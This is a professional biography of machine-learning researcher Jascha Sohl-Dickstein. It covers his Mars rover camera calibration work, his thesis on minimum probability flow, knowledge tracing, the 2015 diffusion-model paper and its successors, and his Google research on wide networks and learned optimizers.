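# Jascha Sohl-Dickstein: a professional biography

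## From Mars cameras to a Berkeley doctorate, to 2012

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein is an American machine-learning researcher, best known for the 2015 paper that introduced diffusion models, the method behind most AI image generators. He spent about a decade at Google Brain and Google DeepMind, then joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The line "Prior to his PhD, he worked on Mars" in his short biography at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, refers to his work on Mars cameras.

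### Calibrating a camera on Mars

Sohl-Dickstein earned a physics degree at Cornell in 2001 and soon afterwards joined the group of the planetary scientist Jim Bell. Bell led work on Pancam, the panoramic colour camera on NASA's rovers Spirit and Opportunity. According to *Pancam Team*, a page of staff biographies from Arizona State University, Sohl-Dickstein worked under the programming lead, Jonathan Joseph, and developed many of the software tools that tracked and analysed the calibration data.

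*Mars Exploration Rover Athena Panoramic Camera (Pancam) investigation* (Bell, Squyres and colleagues, 2003) describes the instrument as a pair of digital cameras 30 centimetres apart on a mast 1.5 metres above the ground. Each camera has a wheel of eight filters. Geologists infer a rock's minerals by comparing how bright it looks through different filters. The comparison is useful only if the numbers in the image file represent light from the rock, but a raw image also contains a good deal of signal from the camera itself.

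*MER/Pancam Data Processing User's Guide* (Bell, Joseph and Sohl-Dickstein, 2004) sets out seven steps for converting a raw file to true brightness. Some are routine, such as subtracting the signal that heat alone produces in the detector, or dividing out the uneven sensitivity of its pixels. A less routine step corrects for "shutter smear", which occurs because Pancam has no mechanical shutter. When an exposure ends, the chip shifts its charge row by row into a masked area over about five milliseconds, and rows still in the open keep collecting light as they move. The software starts with the first row, which has passed no others and so has no smear. It then works through the image, subtracting from each row what that row must have picked up from the rows already corrected. It doubles the correction because clearing the chip before the exposure adds the same amount of smear again.

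Converting the result to physical units was also difficult, because the team had measured the camera's response in the laboratory with an artificial light source, and sunlight on Mars has a different spectrum. They therefore recomputed the conversion using a typical Martian spectrum from the earlier Pathfinder mission. *In-flight calibration and performance of the Mars Exploration Rover Panoramic Camera (Pancam)* (Bell, Joseph and colleagues, 2006) reports that the rovers had by then taken more than 60,000 images, and that the team could verify that the absolute brightness of most of them was right to within about 10%. Calibrating the images quickly was also important, because the mission's planners used them to decide where to drive and what to sample.

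Each rover also carried a small calibration target with surfaces of known reflectance, which the camera photographed for reference. Dust fell on the target, and Sohl-Dickstein worked on the physics of that dust with Jeff Johnson of the US Geological Survey and the Danish physicist Kjartan Kinch. For *Radiative transfer modeling of dust-coated Pancam calibration target materials* (2006), Johnson, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues coated samples of the target's materials with imitation Mars dust in six thicknesses and fitted a two-layer model of how light scatters from them. For *Dust deposition on the Mars Exploration Rover Panoramic Camera (Pancam) calibration targets* (2007), Kinch, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues used images from Mars to estimate that the dust layer grew by one grain diameter about every 100 Martian days on Spirit's target and about every 125 on Opportunity's.

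### A biophysics degree at a neuroscience centre

Sohl-Dickstein left the rover project in 2005 for a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, where he worked in Bruno Olshausen's laboratory at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience. He belonged to Berkeley's Biophysics Graduate Group and his doctorate is in biophysics, though accounts of his career sometimes call it a "neuroscience PhD", which describes the centre. Olshausen and Michael DeWeese advised him and jointly chaired the committee for his thesis, *Efficient Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Probabilistic Models* (2012).

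The question behind it was how people learn to perceive the world. On his page at the centre, Sohl-Dickstein wrote that people seem to learn much of their picture of the world during development, from correlations between light on neighbouring patches of the retina to the rules of social life. Infants extract this structure from unlabelled examples, and how they do so "is not well understood". In machine learning, the same problem is called unsupervised learning.

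One way to attack it is to build a generative model, meaning a model that learns the probability distribution of some data and can produce new examples from it. A good generative model of photographs would give high probability to arrangements of pixels that look like photographs and almost none to static. Most of the thesis concerns a flexible class of probabilistic models that Sohl-Dickstein took from physics. An energy-based model gives each possible state $i$ an energy $E_i$, which depends on adjustable parameters $\theta$, and low-energy states are more probable:

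$$p_i = \frac{\exp(-E_i(\theta))}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_i \exp(-E_i(\theta)).$$

The denominator $Z$ is the partition function, the sum over all possible states that makes the probabilities add up to one. This sum is often too long to compute. For example, 100 units that are each on or off, such as pixels or neurons, have $2^{100}$ joint states, about $10^{30}$. A computer adding a billion terms a second would need about forty trillion years to sum them.

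Training has to lower the energy of the observed data relative to all other states, which $Z$ accounts for. If $Z$ is ignored, a model can lower the energy of every state at once and learn nothing. The usual methods either drew random samples from the model after every adjustment of the parameters, which is slow, or used an approximation. This was a practical obstacle in neuroscience. Sohl-Dickstein noted that researchers could not fit standard models from physics to recordings of more than about 100 neurons.

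### Minimum probability flow

His main answer came from work with Peter Battaglino, a Berkeley physicist, and DeWeese. *Minimum Probability Flow Learning* presents the method. It appeared online in 2009 and in 2011 at ICML, one of the field's main conferences.

Minimum probability flow fits a model to data by treating probability as a fluid spread over the possible states. All of the fluid starts on the states that appear in the data, then flows under rules that would eventually bring it to the model's distribution. It stays still if the model already matches the data, but starts draining out of the observed states at once if the match is poor. The initial rate of drainage indicates how bad the fit is, so the method adjusts the parameters to minimize that rate without waiting for the fluid to settle.

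The rules have to leave the model's distribution undisturbed once the fluid gets there. Physicists have a standard condition that guarantees this, called detailed balance: at equilibrium, as much probability flows from state $i$ to state $j$ as from $j$ to $i$. Many rates satisfy it, and the three chose this one for the flow from $j$ into $i$:

$$\Gamma_{ij} = g_{ij}\,\exp\!\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E_j(\theta) - E_i(\theta)\bigr)\right].$$

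Here $g_{ij}$ is 1 if the two states can exchange probability directly and 0 if they cannot. For connected states, multiplying the rate by the equilibrium probability of the state the flow leaves gives $\exp[-\tfrac{1}{2}(E_i+E_j)]/Z$ in both directions, so the exchange balances, as the condition requires.

The formal objective starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions. Ordinary maximum-likelihood fitting minimises the divergence between the data and the model's final equilibrium. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced the equilibrium with the distribution that exists after the fluid has flowed for a tiny time $\epsilon$. At time zero that distribution is the data itself, so the divergence is zero, and the leading term is the rate at which it grows. That rate works out to be the total flow from observed states into unobserved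 ones. With $N$ for the number of observations, the quantity to minimise is

$$K = \frac{\epsilon}{N} \sum_{\text{observed } j} \;\; \sum_{\text{unobserved } i} g_{ij}\, e^{(E_j - E_i)/2}.$$

The exponential is the square root of the ratio $p_i/p_j$, and $Z$ cancels because both probabilities have it in the denominator. If an observed state lies two units of energy below an unobserved neighbour, the pair contributes $e^{-1}$, about 0.37; if it lies two units above, the pair contributes about 2.7. Minimising $K$ therefore lowers the energy of the observed states relative to their neighbours, while lowering every energy by the same amount leaves $K$ unchanged.

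The inner sum does not have to run over all $10^{30}$ states, because $g_{ij}$ can be zero for almost every pair. For on/off units, the team connected two states only if they differ in a single unit, so a state of 100 units has 100 neighbours. With 20,000 observations, $K$ has at most two million terms. Single flips are enough in principle because a chain of them leads from any state to any other, so the fluid could still reach the model's equilibrium if left to run. They also work well in practice. The team argued informally that this is because, as the fit improves, the states close to the data become the probable ones under the model, and those are the informative ones to compare against.

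The team's main test used an Ising model, which physicists devised to describe magnets and neuroscientists have since applied to cells in the retina. The model consists of on/off units with a coupling strength between each connected pair. The team fixed the couplings in a 10-by-10 grid of units, generated 20,000 samples from it, and used each method to estimate the couplings from the samples alone.

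| Method | Mean square error in couplings | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum probability flow | 0.017 | about 60 seconds |
| Pseudolikelihood | 0.058 | about 800 seconds |
| Contrastive divergence, 1 step | 0.320 | about 20,000 seconds |
| Contrastive divergence, 10 steps | 0.334 | about 20,000 seconds |
| Mean field theory with corrections | 7.770 | 0.1 seconds |

Contrastive divergence, a popular method at the time that Geoffrey Hinton and others developed, compares the data with samples taken a few random steps away from them. Minimum probability flow beat it by a factor of more than 300. Part of that gap comes from the optimiser. Minimum probability flow has a definite function to minimise, so the team could use a standard fast routine, whereas contrastive divergence has no such function and the team had to use simple update steps. Minimum probability flow also beat pseudolikelihood,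 which predicts each unit from all the others, by a factor of thirteen. Both methods used the same routine and data, so this gap is probably the better guide to the method's own merit. Mean field theory finished almost instantly, but its couplings were worse than random guesses, though it does give correct answers in easier regimes, such as high temperature.

*Physical Review Letters* published a version for physicists, also in 2011. Its open copy, *A new method for parameter estimation in probabilistic models* (2020), by the same three authors, describes fitting as inferring couplings from behaviour, the reverse of a physicist's usual task of predicting behaviour from known couplings. It also adds a comparison with earlier work by Tamara Broderick and colleagues on 40 fully connected units. Minimum probability flow took about 15 seconds on one eight-core machine, while Broderick's group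 had needed about 200 seconds on a cluster of 100 processors for a similar task.

They also tried the method on patches of natural photographs, with a model simple enough to fit exactly. The average log-likelihood, which measures how well a model predicts the data, started at −189.23. Exact fitting raised it to −120.33 and minimum probability flow raised it to −120.61, so the shortcut worked almost as well. Both versions learned filters that respond to edges, much as cells in the primary visual cortex do.

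Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues acknowledged that the method's objective takes no account of any region of states with no direct connection to the data. For continuous quantities, connecting nearest neighbours proved inadequate, and they needed a more elaborate scheme for choosing connections. The method also requires a model without hidden variables, unless they can first be removed by algebra. But where the energy depends linearly on the parameters, as in the Ising model, the objective has no false minima, and with enough data from a model of the same form, its minimum lies at the true parameters.

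The three acknowledged that Javier Movellan had already proposed the central idea, minimising the initial flow away from the data, for continuous states that spread by diffusion. They generalised it to discrete states and to almost any dynamics, and showed that Movellan's method and another called score matching were special cases. ICML named the result a "Distinguished Paper". Before that, in the blog post *NIPS 2010* (2010), a researcher had recommended it to anyone who liked "nice math and probabilistic models", along with another unpublished paper of Sohl-Dickstein's, on video.

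### Video, image models and borrowed physics

The video paper, with Jimmy Wang and Olshausen, was about how images change from one frame to the next. The three trained a model based on Lie groups, which are families of smooth transformations, such as rotations, that can be built up from infinitesimal steps. The model learned those steps from the differences between frames of natural video, without the kinds of motion being specified in advance. Wang and Sohl-Dickstein also tried using the learned transformations for video compression.

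Minimum probability flow trains a model without computing the partition function $Z$, but without $Z$ there is no direct way to tell how probable the model makes new data, or whether it fits better than another model. *Hamiltonian Annealed Importance Sampling for partition function estimation* (Sohl-Dickstein and Culpepper, 2012) offered a faster way to estimate $Z$. It built on a 2001 method by the statistician Radford Neal, which starts from a simple distribution whose $Z$ is known, gradually turns it into the difficult one, and calculates the unknown $Z$ from the changes in energy along the way. Sohl-Dickstein and Jack Culpepper gave each sample a momentum, as if it were a particle rolling over the energy landscape, and let it keep some of that momentum from one stage to the next, so that the samples explored more ground for the same amount of computation. They used the method to score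 several leading models of natural images on a common scale.

Sohl-Dickstein described most of his projects as using "ideas from statistical mechanics and dynamical systems". The rates in minimum probability flow, for example, come from detailed balance, and the moving particles follow Hamilton's equations from classical mechanics. Neal's gradual transformation corresponds directly to the Jarzynski equality, a 1997 result in thermodynamics that recovers a difference in free energy from the work done in driving a system out of equilibrium. Free energy is essentially the logarithm of a partition function, so physicists and statisticians are estimating the same quantity. Sohl-Dickstein and Culpepper inferred from this correspondence that the random error in the estimate can shrink to zero if the transformation is slow enough.

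Sohl-Dickstein pointed out in his thesis that the flow of probability need not imitate "any real physical process, such as diffusion", as long as it ends at the right distribution.

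## Stanford, Khan Academy and the invention of diffusion models

In August 2012, after leaving Berkeley, Sohl-Dickstein wrote on his old page there that he was "now a postdoc in Surya Ganguli's lab at Stanford" and was also working with Khan Academy, a non-profit that offers free lessons and exercises online. Later biographies use other titles. ICLR's, for example, calls him a "visiting scholar" in Ganguli's laboratory and an "academic resident" at Khan Academy. The titles may differ because of who paid him, since his best-known paper of the period lists Khan Academy and the US Office of Naval Research as his funders.

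### Predicting a student's next answer

Knowledge tracing is the problem of predicting whether a student will get the next exercise right. A teaching site can use these predictions to skip material that is too easy or too hard. *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (Piech, Bassen and colleagues, 2015) applied a neural network to the problem, which *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) describes as the field's first use of deep learning. Chris Piech of Stanford was the paper's first author, and Sohl-Dickstein, affiliated with both Stanford and Khan Academy, was its last.

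The standard method, Bayesian knowledge tracing, treats each skill separately and assumes that a student either has it or does not. It fits four numbers per skill: the chance that the student knew it at the start, the chance of learning it at each exercise, the chance of a lucky guess and the chance of a slip. Its classic form assumes that students never forget a skill.

Piech and colleagues replaced this with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running summary forward. In the simpler of their two versions, the summary $h_t$ and the predictions $y_t$ follow

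$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hx}x_t + W_{hh}h_{t-1} + b_h), \qquad y_t = \sigma(W_{yh}h_t + b_y).$$

The input $x_t$ encodes which exercise the student has just tried and whether the answer was right. The matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned in training, and $\sigma$ maps each output to a value between 0 and 1. The output lists the student's predicted chance of success on every type of exercise, so a wrong answer about the slope of a line can lower the prediction for graphing equations, even if nobody has specified that the two are related.

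The team's main results used an LSTM, a more elaborate network that holds information for longer. The Khan Academy data covered 1.4 million exercises of 69 types from the eighth-grade mathematics course. The team scored its models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher prediction to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

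| Data | Students | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy | 47,495 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Assistments, a public benchmark | 15,931 | 0.69 (best published) | 0.86 |
| Simulated students, five concepts | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The team also used the trained network to choose exercises. Planning eight exercises ahead led to higher predicted knowledge than the textbook strategies of mixing topics or teaching them in blocks. But the students in this test were simulated by the same network, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would work in real classrooms. Piech and colleagues planned a controlled experiment on the Khan Academy site.

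The improvement was smaller than first reported. Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, reran the older method on Assistments and got 0.73, whereas Piech's team had reported 0.67 for the same method. They suspected that the team had computed the two methods' scores differently. When they also changed the older method to allow for students forgetting, it reached 0.83. They estimated that the scoring difference accounted for about a third of the original gap and forgetting for about half. After they extended the older method further to account for differences in ability and to group exercises into skills, it matched the network on average across four datasets. They could not check the Khan Academy result because the organisation did not release the data, so that gap may be too large as well.

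Khajah and colleagues still credited the network with generality, since it did well without any analysis of how students learn. But it used about 250,000 parameters for 50 skills, compared with 200 in the classic method, and hardly any of the network's parameters mean anything to a teacher. *Representation Learning of Auxiliary Concepts for Improved Student Modeling and Exercise Recommendation* (2025) likewise reports that deep knowledge tracing typically beats the traditional models but is hard to interpret.

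### How a diffusion model works

Meanwhile Sohl-Dickstein had gone back to the problem of his thesis. A generative model flexible enough for photographs usually has a partition function, or normalising constant, that nobody can compute. Minimum probability flow, his method from Berkeley, reduced that difficulty but did not remove it. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), he and three co-authors avoided it by building the model from a long chain of steps, each simple enough to have a known normalising constant. The co-authors were Eric Weiss at Berkeley, and Niru Maheswaranathan and Ganguli at Stanford.

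The idea comes from the physics of diffusion, which Quanta Magazine's *The Physics Principle That Inspired Modern AI Art* explains with a drop of ink in water. At first the ink forms a blob whose shape is hard to describe mathematically. It then spreads until the water is evenly pale blue, which is easy to describe. Running the process backwards would turn this even state back into the blob. In a diffusion model, each ink molecule corresponds to a whole image, plotted as a point in a space with one axis per pixel, and the density of the ink corresponds to probability.

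The forward process destroys an image by adding a little noise at a time:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $x_0$ is the original image, $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance 1. The number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise is added at step $t$. The first term shrinks the image slightly so that pixel values that start with variance 1 keep that variance as noise is added.

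Suppose that $\beta_t$ is 0.02 at every step, so the noise added makes up 2% of the total variance. Each step multiplies the remaining signal by $\sqrt{0.98}$, or about 0.99. After 200 steps the factor is $0.98^{100}$, so about 13% of the original signal's amplitude remains and noise makes up about 98% of the variance. After 1,000 steps, the number the team used for most of its image models, about 0.004% of the amplitude would remain. The result is static, which a computer can produce without any model.

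Undoing all of this in one jump would be very hard. Take a toy case in which every "image" is a single number, either −1 or +1. Given only the noisy end result, either starting point is about equally likely, so the correct reversal is a distribution with two separate peaks. For photographs it would need a peak for every plausible picture. A small step is much easier to reverse, because the previous image must have been close to the present one. Bayes' rule gives

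$$q(x_{t-1}\,|\,x_t) \;\propto\; q(x_t\,|\,x_{t-1})\;q(x_{t-1}),$$

where $q$ stands for probabilities in the forward process. If $\beta_t$ is small, the first factor on the right is a narrow Gaussian in $x_{t-1}$. Across so narrow a range, the logarithm of the second factor is close to a straight line, and multiplying a Gaussian by the exponential of a straight line moves its centre but leaves it a Gaussian. The team took the general result from a 1949 paper by the mathematician William Feller. In slides for a later talk, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues illustrated it with Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The particles make small Gaussian jumps whether time runs forwards or backwards.

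The only unknowns, then, are the mean and variance of each backward step, which a neural network estimates from the noisy image and the step number. Learning a distribution therefore becomes regression, or fitting a function to examples. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, draws a slightly cleaner image from the Gaussian the network specifies, and repeats the process with that image until it reaches step zero.

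### The training bound

Training should maximise $L$, the average log-probability that the model gives to real images. Computing $L$ directly would mean adding up every path by which noise could turn into a given image. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reused the trick behind the Jarzynski equality and Radford Neal's annealing method, which Sohl-Dickstein had worked with at Berkeley. They drew paths from the forward process, which is cheap, and averaged the ratio between each path's probability under the learned reverse process and its probability under the forward one. $L$ contains the logarithm of that average. Taking the average of the logarithms instead can only make the result smaller, and it gives a lower bound $K$ that a computer can evaluate:

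$$L \;\ge\; K = -\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)\,\big\|\,p(x_{t-1}|x_t)\big)\Big] + \text{terms set by the noise schedule}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of mismatch that also underlies minimum probability flow, and $T$ is the number of steps. The distribution $q(x_{t-1}|x_t,x_0)$ is the correct one for a single backward step when the original image is known, as it is during training. The network's distribution, $p(x_{t-1}|x_t)$, is computed without the original. Both are Gaussians, so a short formula gives the divergence between them, and raising $K$ means bringing the network's Gaussian closer to the correct one at every step. As the steps become infinitely small, which physicists call a quasi-static process, the forward and reverse paths can match exactly and the bound can equal $L$.

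### What the 2015 model could do

The team began with toy problems. One was a two-dimensional spiral, which the model learned with 40 steps and a network of 16 hidden units. Another was a set of 20-digit binary strings with a 1 in every fifth place. For binary data, the noise flips digits at random, and the network learns the probability of flipping each one back. A perfect model would score −2.322 bits per string, and the diffusion model scored at least −2.414.

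The team tested the model on images of handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), tree bark, and "dead leaves", which are artificial pictures of overlapping circles. On dead leaves, its log-likelihood of 1.489 bits per pixel beat the previous record of 1.244. On digits it scored 317 bits, slightly behind the 325 of generative adversarial networks (GANs), a rival method from 2014 that trains an image generator against a second network trained to detect generated images. The digit scores are rough estimates based on generated samples, a measure the team used because most earlier papers had. Real training images scored 349 on it.

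An early version of the paper reported better results on CIFAR-10. Stored pixels take only 256 distinct values, and the model had raised its likelihood score by fitting those values rather than by modelling images better. The team added noise to blur the values and published lower results.

The model could also repair images with no extra training. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues replaced the central 100-by-100-pixel square of a bark photograph with noise, then ran the reverse process while holding the surrounding pixels at their known values. The model filled the gap with plausible bark and continued a crack that ran in from the left. This kind of conditioning was difficult with most other generative models, and the team presented the ability to do it easily as one of their method's main advantages.

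### From coloured blobs to image generators

Sohl-Dickstein recalled being excited by the first CIFAR-10 samples, though he had to squint at them and thought, "I think that colored blob looks like a truck." But he told Quanta Magazine, "I don't think at the time this was seen as exciting." GANs made better-looking pictures and were much faster, since a diffusion model had to run its network once for every step. However, a GAN trained on many kinds of animal may end up drawing only dogs, a problem diffusion models did not have.

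Yang Song, then a doctoral student at Stanford, and his adviser, Stefano Ermon, made the next advance without trying to improve on the 2015 paper. In *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), they trained a network to estimate the score, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, which is the direction of change that raises an image's probability fastest. The score also avoids the partition function, $Z$, because $Z$ is the same for every image and drops out of the gradient.

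A network cannot learn the score in regions with no data, where generation has to begin. They solved this problem by adding noise to the training images at many levels, from heavy to nearly invisible, so that the noisy data filled the empty regions. One network learned the score at every level, and generation started at the heaviest noise level and ended at the lightest. On CIFAR-10 the method reached 8.87 on the inception score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety. This was then a record for models trained without category labels.

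Song and Ermon did mention minimum probability flow, as a technique that typically works well only on low-dimensional data, but Song told Quanta that he "was not aware of diffusion models at all". After the paper came out, Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Google, emailed him to point out how closely the two methods were related. If a noisy image is $x_t = a\,x_0 + s\,\varepsilon$, where $a$ is the surviving share of the original and $s$ is the size of the noise, then the score of $x_t$ given $x_0$ is $-\varepsilon/s$. A network that can estimate the noise in an image can therefore estimate the score, and vice versa.

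Jonathan Ho, who had just finished a doctorate at Berkeley, used this connection to redesign the 2015 model. He published *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* with Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel in 2020. As Bain Capital Ventures' *Diffusion Without Tears*, a technical history on an investment firm's site, sets out, they kept the forward step, the Gaussian reverse step and the bound. The main change was a simpler training objective:

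$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\big\|^2.$$

The program picks an image and a step at random, adds the amount of noise for that step, and penalises the network $\varepsilon_\theta$ for the squared error in its estimate of that noise. It can skip the steps in between because a sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian. In the example above, it would reach step 200 directly by multiplying the image by 0.13 and adding noise of variance 0.98. With this objective and newer network designs, the pictures matched or beat those of GANs on a standard measure of quality. OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the open model Stable Diffusion all used variations of Ho's method.

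Sohl-Dickstein then helped to join the two lines of work. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, with Song, Diederik Kingma, Abhishek Kumar, Ermon and Ben Poole, appeared online in late 2020 and at ICLR in 2021. Kingma and Poole were not new to the subject, as the 2015 paper thanks both for discussions. The six let the steps become infinitely small, which turns the chain into an equation for continuous random motion:

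$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw.$$

The function $f$ is a steady drift, $g$ sets the strength of the noise, and $dw$ is an infinitesimal random kick. For small $\beta$, $\sqrt{1-\beta}$ is about $1-\beta/2$, so the 2015 process has drift $-\tfrac{1}{2}\beta x$ and noise strength $\sqrt{\beta}$. Song and Ermon's process has no drift, only growing noise. Both run backwards by the same equation:

$$dx = \big[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]\,dt + g(t)\,d\bar{w}.$$

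Here $p_t$ is the distribution of the noisy images at time $t$, and $d\bar{w}$ is the random kick with time reversed. The score is the only unknown in the equation. The paper also showed that halving the score term and dropping the random kicks gives an ordinary differential equation with the same distribution of images at every moment. With this equation, the same starting noise always produces the same image. According to Bain Capital Ventures, this opened the way to generating images in a few steps or even one, which addressed the method's main drawback in 2015, its slowness.

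In March 2026 Sony AI's *On Writing The Principles of Diffusion Models* called diffusion models "a go-to approach for high-quality generation". Their uses include images, video, speech and protein design, according to freeCodeCamp's *AI Paper Review Deep Unsupervised Learning Using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. They are also spreading to text. Ermon, a guest on the podcast *The Information Bottleneck* in March 2026, runs Inception, which builds commercial diffusion language models.

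### Who invented diffusion models?

Sohl-Dickstein's ICLR biography calls him "most (in)famous for inventing diffusion models". There is a good case for this label, because the 2015 paper already contains the gradual noising, the learned Gaussian reversal, the training bound and working samples, and Ho's team kept that basic structure. Sohl-Dickstein was the first author, and the paper's physics continues the work he had been doing since Berkeley.

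He was one of four authors, though, and Bain Capital Ventures credits the invention to the paper and names all four. They drew on older work, taking the reversal result from Feller and the idea of gradually converting one distribution into another from Jarzynski and Neal. They also acknowledged that their bound resembled those in recent papers by other groups, including one by Kingma and Max Welling.

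It is harder to judge how much of the later success is due to the 2015 paper. Song reached a closely related method without, as he remembers it, knowing about diffusion models, so the field might well have developed them anyway. Notes on Ermon's podcast interview credit his group with the first "score-based diffusion model paper", which is fair if the emphasis is on "score-based". Ho, Jain and Abbeel then made the images good enough for other people to care. Sohl-Dickstein can reasonably be called the "inventor" in the sense that he was lead author of the paper that first set out the method and showed that it worked, but the term overstates his role if it means that today's image generators are mainly his doing.

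## Google Brain and Google DeepMind, about 2015 to 2024

Sohl-Dickstein moved to Google in about 2015 and joined Google Brain, the company's deep-learning research group. An undated DeepAI profile lists him as a staff research scientist there. By 2023, his ICLR biography listed him as a senior staff research scientist leading a team with interests across machine learning, physics and neuroscience. That April, Google merged Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind, where he became a principal scientist.

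The ICLR biography lists his recent subjects as the theory of very large networks, learned optimizers and the abilities of language models. The team included people from outside the field. Jaehoon Lee, for example, worked on theoretical high-energy physics before joining Google in 2017 through Brain's residency programme, according to Google Research's *Jaehoon Lee*. Jiri Hron was a student researcher in the group for most of his Cambridge doctorate.

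### Very wide networks

Sohl-Dickstein studied the infinite-width limit, the simplified behaviour that a neural network approaches as its layers are made wider. A network's training involves too many interacting weights to analyse by hand, and physicists often handle such systems by studying an extreme case like this one. He worked on it mainly with Lee, Jeffrey Pennington, Samuel Schoenholz, Roman Novak and Yasaman Bahri.

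Before training, a network's weights are random numbers. In a layer fed by $n$ units with values $x_j$, unit $i$ receives

$$h_i = \frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \omega_{ij}\, x_j + b_i,$$

where the $\omega_{ij}$ are independent random weights with variance 1, $\sigma_w$ sets their overall strength, and $b_i$ is a random offset. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions follows a Gaussian. The same holds for several inputs at once: over all the random weights the network could have started with, its outputs for any set of images follow a joint Gaussian. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its covariance $\mathcal{K}(x,x')$ states how closely the outputs for two images $x$ and $x'$ tend to agree, and a short calculation gives it layer by layer.

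Radford Neal, whose annealing method Sohl-Dickstein had used at Berkeley, studied infinite networks in this way in 1994. Lee, Bahri, Novak, Schoenholz, Pennington and Sohl-Dickstein extended the idea to deep networks in 2018, and a group led by Alexander Matthews published a similar result the same year. The method lets a program compute the predictions of an infinitely wide Bayesian network without training a network. Given training images $X$ with labels $Y$, the average prediction for a new image $x$ is $\mathcal{K}(x,X)\,\mathcal{K}(X,X)^{-1}\,Y$, a weighted sum of the known labels.

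Most people train networks by gradient descent, though, and this is harder to analyse because changing one weight alters the effect of all the others. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, proved that this complication fades as the width grows. The network's output $f_t$ after training time $t$ then follows the straight-line approximation around its starting weights $\theta_0$:

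$$f_t(x) \approx f_0(x) + \nabla_\theta f_0(x) \cdot (\theta_t - \theta_0).$$

A rough example shows why. Suppose a network has a million weights, each of size about 1, and changing any one of them changes the output by a thousandth as much. Training can then raise the output by 1 by moving every weight by 0.001, because each weight contributes a millionth. Each weight has moved by only about 0.1% of its size, so the gradient is almost the same as at the start and the straight line still fits. The output is therefore nearly linear in the weights, though it is still a complicated function of the image.

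For squared error, the linear model has an exact solution. On the training images it is

$$f_t(X) = Y + e^{-\eta\,\Theta\,t}\,\big(f_0(X) - Y\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler had introduced in 2018. It measures how much a training step on one image changes the output for another. With a single training image and $\eta\Theta = 0.1$, the error falls to 37% of its starting value by $t=10$ and to 14% by $t=20$.

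The theory matched real networks well. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, on 128 examples. The average and spread of their predictions followed the formulas throughout training. A wide version of a standard image classifier also stayed close to its linear counterpart on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

The approximation has several limitations. The proof needs a learning rate below a certain threshold. The gap between a network and its linear version shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ but grows with the amount of data. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing late in training, and the two models can diverge. More fundamentally, the hidden units' activity also hardly changes in the infinite-width limit, so the network keeps using its initial random features instead of learning better ones. Lénaïc Chizat,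 Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach called this "lazy training" and argued that it may be too simple to describe realistic networks.

The evidence that Lee and colleagues cited on this was mixed. Infinite networks performed as well as finite ones, or better, for many fully connected designs, but finite ones performed better among convolutional networks without pooling. Lee and colleagues also accepted that some layers of modern networks may be far from the linear regime. The theory is probably best read as an exact account of one kind of training and a poor guide to models whose value lies in the features they learn. Several of the group later turned to the more practical question of how to set learning rates as a model grows. dblp's *Jascha Sohl-Dickstein* lists their 2024 paper on it, *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*.

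### Training the training algorithm

Sohl-Dickstein spent years working with Luke Metz, Niru Maheswaranathan, James Harrison and Daniel Freeman on learned optimizers, which are neural networks trained to update another network's weights. They are an alternative to the usual optimizers, such as Adam, which are hand-designed formulas for turning gradients into weight changes. Engineers still have to tune the settings of these formulas, such as the learning rate, for each new problem.

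This takes two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop is ordinary training, except that a network $U$ chooses each step:

$$\phi_{t+1} = \phi_t - U(g_t, \ldots;\, \theta).$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the weights of the model in training, $g_t$ for the gradient, and $\theta$ for the optimizer's own weights. In plain gradient descent, $U$ would be the learning rate times $g_t$. The outer loop, or meta-training, runs the inner loop to the end, measures the final loss, and adjusts $\theta$ so that the next model finishes with a lower loss.

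The outer loop takes a lot of computation because each measurement requires a whole training run. It is also unstable, since a tiny change in $\theta$ can make the run turn out quite differently. The team therefore used evolution strategies, which test many random variations of $\theta$ and estimate from the results which direction helps on average, smoothing out the most erratic behaviour.

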